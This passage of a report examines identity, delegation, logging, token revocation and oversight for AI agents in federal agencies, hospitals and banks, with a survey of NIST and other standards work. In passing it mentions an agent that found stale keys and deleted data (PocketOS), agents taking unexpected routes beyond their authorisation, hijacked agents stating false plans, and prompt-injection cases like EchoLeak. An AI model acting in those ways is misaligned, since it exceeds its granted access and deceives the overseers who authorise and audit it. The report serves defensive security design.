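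*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on AI agents proposed for power systems, alongside work on vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. In all four fields, it found a gap between performance on benchmarks and the demands of real operation. It also found that formal proofs were rarely combined with checks while the agent runs, and that human oversight was weak. The paper calls for graded certification like that in aviation, where the evidence a system needs depends on the harm its failure could cause. Until something similar exists, an operator has to rely largely on its own tests and on limits like those in the pump example.

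### Health care and finance

Hospitals share several of a plant's problems, including old devices that are hard to patch and equipment that patients depend on. In November 2025 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government, previewed a series of voluntary AI security guidance documents for the sector. They cover staff training, cyber defence, governance, medical device security and AI from suppliers. Federal law separately requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records, and makers of new connected medical devices to show the regulator how they will find and fix security flaws.

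Financial supervisors issue their own statements on AI security. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent a letter to the banks, insurers and other firms it regulates, explaining how to handle AI risks under its existing cybersecurity regulation. The letter created no new duties, but the regulation is binding. The department was particularly concerned about deepfakes, and advised firms to use proofs of identity that a fake voice or video can't imitate, such as security keys. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from the member countries, issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025 that sets no rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage the risks of their technology and its suppliers, whether or not the technology includes AI.

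## US federal agencies, NIST and the standards for agent identity

Most companies can choose whether to adopt zero trust, but US civilian agencies have been required to since January 2022. In a memorandum issued that month, M-22-09, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises their spending for the president, gave them until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet specific goals.

Agencies built their zero-trust programmes around employees and their computers. Kovalsky argues that the checks rely on human signals such as behaviour, location and the state of a device, so an agent that logs in once can act for the rest of the session without triggering another check. NIST's model allows for checks on software, but agencies have to build them.

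### The mandate and its progress

The Pentagon has a separate target of reaching a defined level of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2027, and the NSA published implementation guidelines in January 2026 to help. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Greg Bird, a CISA official, said in November that 20 of the Pentagon's 24 major IT programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. He said 90 per cent of large agencies had begun, as had about 87 per cent of the rest of the government.

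The day before, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had reported less favourable results in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026). Only five of 22 large civilian agencies had covered all the selected OMB and NIST guidance in their plans. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

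The two results are compatible because Bird counted agencies that had started, while GAO examined written plans. An agency with a poor plan may still have good controls. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) names the five as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. Its headline overstates what GAO established about them.

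Some federal agencies had not fully identified the people, programs and equipment on their own networks. This gap matters for AI agents because, under the Five Eyes guidance, organisations should compare a register of agents with the agents actually running. That is hard for an agency that does not know everything on its network.

OMB can order civilian agencies to adopt a control and can question their budgets. NIST writes most of the technical guidance, which is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it. Kovalsky says knowing what an AI agent can reach has been "a named federal security requirement" since the Five Eyes document, but that document isn't binding. OMB's zero-trust memo, M-22-09, is binding but says far less about agents.

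OMB has also become less interested in counting completed tasks. Nick Polk, its cybersecurity chief, said in July that an agency could complete every task and still be unable to stop a skilled intruder, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Cyber Branch Chief Pushes for Smarter Cyber Spending*. He prefers measures such as how long an agency takes to detect an incident.

### A log with the wrong name in it

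In May 2026 OMB updated its rules on what agencies must log. ExecutiveBiz's *Splunk's Bill Rowan Urges Cyber Readiness Assessment Under New OMB Logging Memo* reports 11 baseline requirements, meant to help agencies detect and investigate suspicious activity. But more logging doesn't help much if the entries identify the wrong actor.

Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, explains in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that when an agent uses its user's login, the log may show the employee's account opening a system without showing whether the employee did it, an agent did it for them, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish a task. The table applies this to the imaginary company's invoice agent.

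| Login the agent uses | Log entry | What an investigator still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | Clerk drafted a payment | Whether the clerk or the agent did it |
| The agent's own | Invoice agent drafted a payment | Who asked for it |
| The agent's own, with authority from the clerk | Invoice agent, for the clerk, on invoice 118, drafted a payment | Whether the clerk's request or text in the invoice caused it |

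Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST report in the agency's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that people commonly give agents their personal and work logins. They say this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on non-repudiation.

Fisher and Galluzzo consider agents on employees' own computers especially difficult. An agent that runs under the employee's account may also find old keys in local files, as the PocketOS agent did. An organisation can give the agent its own identity, but the log will be accurate only if the agent can't reach the employee's credentials. They therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox or a similarly restricted environment.

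Even the third kind of log entry does not show who gave the instruction, and official definitions now depend on that. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action against its operator's rules without instruction from the operator or an attacker. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but EchoLeak would not, because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. To tell the two kinds of case apart, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read as well as whom it was working for.

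### Delegation, step by step

In delegation, the user lends an agent part of their authority and the system records that it did so. With the standards that NIST is considering, the invoice agent could receive and use the clerk's authority as follows:

1. The company registers the agent under its own name. When the agent's program starts, the company's identity service checks it and issues a cryptographic identity. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying programs, can do this without anyone storing a password on the machine.
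2. The clerk logs in and asks the agent to process invoice 118, for £4,200.
3. The company's authorisation server issues a token. It names the agent, the clerk, the task, the one service that may accept the token, and an expiry time five minutes away. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often as broad as "payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express a narrower one, such as drafting one payment of up to £4,200 to one supplier.
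4. The agent sends the bound token to the payment system, with a proof signed by its private key.
5. The payment system verifies the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry. It then asks the policy decision point whether this agent may do this for this clerk. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the question so that products from different suppliers can exchange it.
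6. The payment system saves the draft and logs the agent, the clerk, the task and the decision.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a similar arrangement for its customers, in which each request carries details of the user and each service applies that user's permissions. A cap on the agent's role further limits what the agent can do for any user.

The process becomes harder when agents call other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check the supplier's tax number, and the second agent queries an outside service. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control company Permit.io, points out that the outside service often receives only the second agent's credential, so it has no information about the clerk or the limits on the task. Each agent should pass on a narrower token that still carries the original details. A specification called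 Transaction Tokens is meant to make this possible, but it is unfinished.

Several commenters on Fisher and Galluzzo's post objected that a valid identity and permission don't show that an agent is still doing the job it received. One noted that an agent can switch tools or find another route to its goal after the system has authorised it. A narrow token partly addresses this, because the invoice agent can use it only for one draft. But nobody can write such a narrow permission in advance for a vaguer job, such as "sort out our overdue accounts". NIST asked for ideas on this problem in February.

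### Taking access back

Revoking a token means ending its access before it expires. The simplest tokens are hard to revoke because each service can check the signature by itself. This makes them fast and lets them keep working if the authorisation server breaks down, but a service that never contacts the server can't detect that a token has been cancelled. NIST and CISA acknowledge in their guidance *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, completed on 15 September 2026, that such tokens can't always be revoked across a whole system, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

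To enforce cancelled access, an organisation can make each service check every request with the server that issues tokens, have that server notify services of cancellations, or keep tokens short-lived. The choice matters more for agents than for people because agents can make requests faster. If a hijacked agent makes ten requests a second and its access is cancelled just after it receives a token, an hour-long token leaves time for 36,000 more requests and a five-minute token leaves time for 3,000. Checking every request with the server would allow almost none, but all work would then depend on that server. A company could reasonably use the server check for payments and five-minute tokens for reading routine files.

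Cancelling one token may leave others in use, because the agent may have passed authority to other agents. The agent may also be able to request a new token. An organisation therefore has to remove the agent's registration, stop the server from issuing it new tokens, and cancel any tokens already issued further down the chain. Organisations can use the SCIM standard to remove an identity from many systems at once, but SCIM doesn't determine who gets access.

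More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026, where participants said that incident response methods for containing AI agents were underdeveloped. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. They wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents by withdrawing their permissions.

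Atsign, which sells identity software, argued in a comment under Fisher and Galluzzo's post that revocation should also cover data an agent has already received, and said its product does this. That could work for data that stays encrypted until the owner's server releases a key, but not for a copy that an agent has already pasted into an email.

All of these measures rely on the key that the authorisation server uses to sign tokens. A thief who has that key can write any agent, user and expiry into a token. The Drift thieves used genuine tokens, but Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The forged tokens worked partly because Microsoft's systems accepted a key meant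 for consumer accounts as valid for organisations.

NIST and CISA recommend using a signing key for no more than 90 days in the most sensitive systems and preferably less than a year elsewhere. They had planned to require dedicated security hardware for signing in the most sensitive systems, but the final text also accepts other isolated methods. The guidance makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the keys and supplying logs, while customers set permissions and watch for misuse. This resembles secure by design, because most customers couldn't protect a provider's signing key themselves.

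### What is final and what is draft

The token guidance is the most finished part of NIST's recent work on identity, but it covers agents only at a high level. NIST's work specifically on agents started in February 2026 at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to users, logging their actions and tracking the data they take in. Tracking that data would supply the information missing from the third row of the log table. The paper suggests office work, security operations and software development as settings for the project.

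The paper consists largely of questions. Booth and colleagues asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to handle an answer that combines data from several sources when the user is allowed to see only some of them. They also asked how an agent might convey its intent. Comparing an agent's stated plan with its later actions would be useful, but a hijacked agent could state a false plan.

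The project initially left out agents from outside the organisation, so it would not have covered a case like the gym booking. NIST has since widened the work to include consumers. Galluzzo said the centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

In September the centre outlined a demonstration in which agents would have to identify themselves and obtain permission as they help write, test and release software, according to Greatwood's article in FedScoop. Software development is a sensible place to start because coding agents already have wide access. But software teams understand credentials better than most staff, so a method that works for them may still be too complicated for a benefits office.

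The next month, Booth (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Under the tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's own decisions. The agent should be unable to alter its log, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher.

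NIST concedes that existing standards and products don't yet meet every tenet. The documents therefore have very different standing:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-22-09 | Issued 2022; deadline passed in September 2024 | Binding on civilian agencies |
| NIST's zero-trust model | Final since 2020 | Guidance |
| NIST and CISA's token guidance | Final since September 2026 | Voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it |
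| NIST's agent identity paper | Draft, February 2026 | None |
| NIST's ten tenets | Blog post, October 2026 | None |
| NIST's practice guide on agent identity | Planned | None |

On its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page, the NCCoE still describes itself as soliciting comments, which it now accepts continuously. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026. It doesn't refer to a more advanced kind of system, and readers searching for NIST's work need both terms.

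Other NIST projects adapt its existing security guidance to AI. In August 2025 the institute proposed control overlays, which adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In December it issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which does the same for its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The overlays may matter more to federal agencies, because federal rules already require them to choose controls from that catalogue. In February 2026 NIST's AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry to develop standards and support research on agent security.

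### Who is shaping the standards

NIST is choosing among standards that other bodies write. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers develop the internet's technical rules, maintains OAuth and is working on Transaction Tokens. The OpenID Foundation, whose members include technology companies and banks, maintains a widely used login standard and AuthZEN. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login, is in the early stages of studying how to give an agent a credential tied to its user. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud suppliers and their customers, mainly write guidance for security staff.

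Participants disagree over whether to adapt these standards or replace them, though Galluzzo said that most favour adapting them. Adapting them is faster because companies already use OAuth, and Anthropic's MCP also relies on it. Hushmesh, which is developing a different system, argued in a comment on NIST's August post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its administrators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each has to trust all the others. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that let a recipient verify these dependencies. It has a commercial interest, but the problem is real, as the thefts from Salesloft's customers showed. Adapting existing standards first still seems better, because shared logins and permanent keys cause much of the present harm and OAuth can already replace both.

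The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned NIST that users and agents expect more detailed control than identity systems yet provide. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, proposed attaching an agent's identity and permissions to the sealed environment where the agent runs, so that the same boundary applies whatever model it uses. This approach would also suit Spruce's business. Each agent would need its own environment, because otherwise reviewers could not identify which agent had acted from the log.

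The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is written for security chiefs, system designers and the engineers who run agents. It does not cover model training or content safety. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for lasting logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. The coalitions are particularly concerned about agents that buy things.

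Proof of identity may not settle a dispute over those purchases. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, described an agent that presents a valid passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device) although nobody has verified what the user wanted it to do. A face scan would show that the user was present, but they might still have misunderstood the purchase. The lawyer Judie Rinearson noted that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and that the law on delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents.

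Several small software companies commented on NIST's post, but small firms that only use agents, and members of the public, are much harder to find in the process. A company like PocketOS, or a gym member who loses a place to someone else's agent, has a lot at stake but little reason to send NIST dozens of pages of comments. NIST's decision to include consumers should help, provided it consults them and not only the companies that sell to them.

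### How ready agencies say they are

The most specific figures on federal readiness come from the survey that Kovalsky cites. The research firm Market Connections ran it in May 2026 for Netskope, his employer, and questioned 275 IT and security leaders from civilian and defence agencies. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that AI agents and tools should be "managed entities within a zero trust environment, not exceptions to it", but only 11 per cent said that AI was fully integrated into their zero-trust architecture.

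The 11 per cent amounts to about 30 people. The survey counted individuals, not agencies as Kovalsky writes, and several may work for the same agency. The question also covers AI in general, so someone whose agency has a chatbot but no agents could have answered it. The 78 per cent is weaker evidence because it records agreement with a statement that few security managers would reject. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about four points for the first figure and five for the second.

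Netskope sells tools for monitoring this kind of traffic, so it gains if agencies feel unprepared. But GAO, which has no product to sell, found that many agencies had not fully listed their users and equipment, which makes the low figure believable. Neither source measures how many AI agents the agencies run or what those agents can access.

### A person at every step

Officials who face the same shortages disagree about how closely people should supervise agents. MeriTalk reported that at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security programme at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited help from contractors. He wants agents to have narrow permissions, do the work and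 report back, under continuous monitoring.

Rojas trusts agents no more than Phogat does, and they differ mainly on whether human attention can serve as a routine control. Rojas said he would not give an agent his own privileges, because current models aren't mature enough without strong safeguards. Phogat wanted approved models, clear rules for each process, and protection against personal and law-enforcement information leaving the network.

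If an office gives its agents 200 tasks a day and each task takes 50 actions, approving every action at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours a day. Approving each task once would take about 33 minutes. A larger staff could get through all 10,000 actions, but they would soon develop approval fatigue.

Fisher and Galluzzo compare the fatigue caused by repeated approval requests to an attack in which a thief who has a password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. They mention "flight plans", which let a user approve a sequence of actions in advance, as one way to reduce the number of requests. They also warn that an agent may ask its user for a password or other sensitive information, which it could use to impersonate the user. The MCP standard warns against asking for such information.

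A flight plan would suit much of the Department of Agriculture's routine work, but it fits less well when an agent must adapt to what it finds. Phogat's position is stronger for decisions that affect someone's liberty or disclose an investigation, because nobody can fully reverse them. Even then, an agency could let an agent gather the records under a narrowly scoped token and require an officer to decide.

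Rojas's approach depends on someone acting on what the monitoring finds, and an agency too short of staff to approve actions may also be too short of staff to answer alerts. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet said at the same event that employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch". For Rojas's plan to work, an automatic system would also need to be able to use that switch, and the agency would need to be able to revoke every token the agent had passed on.
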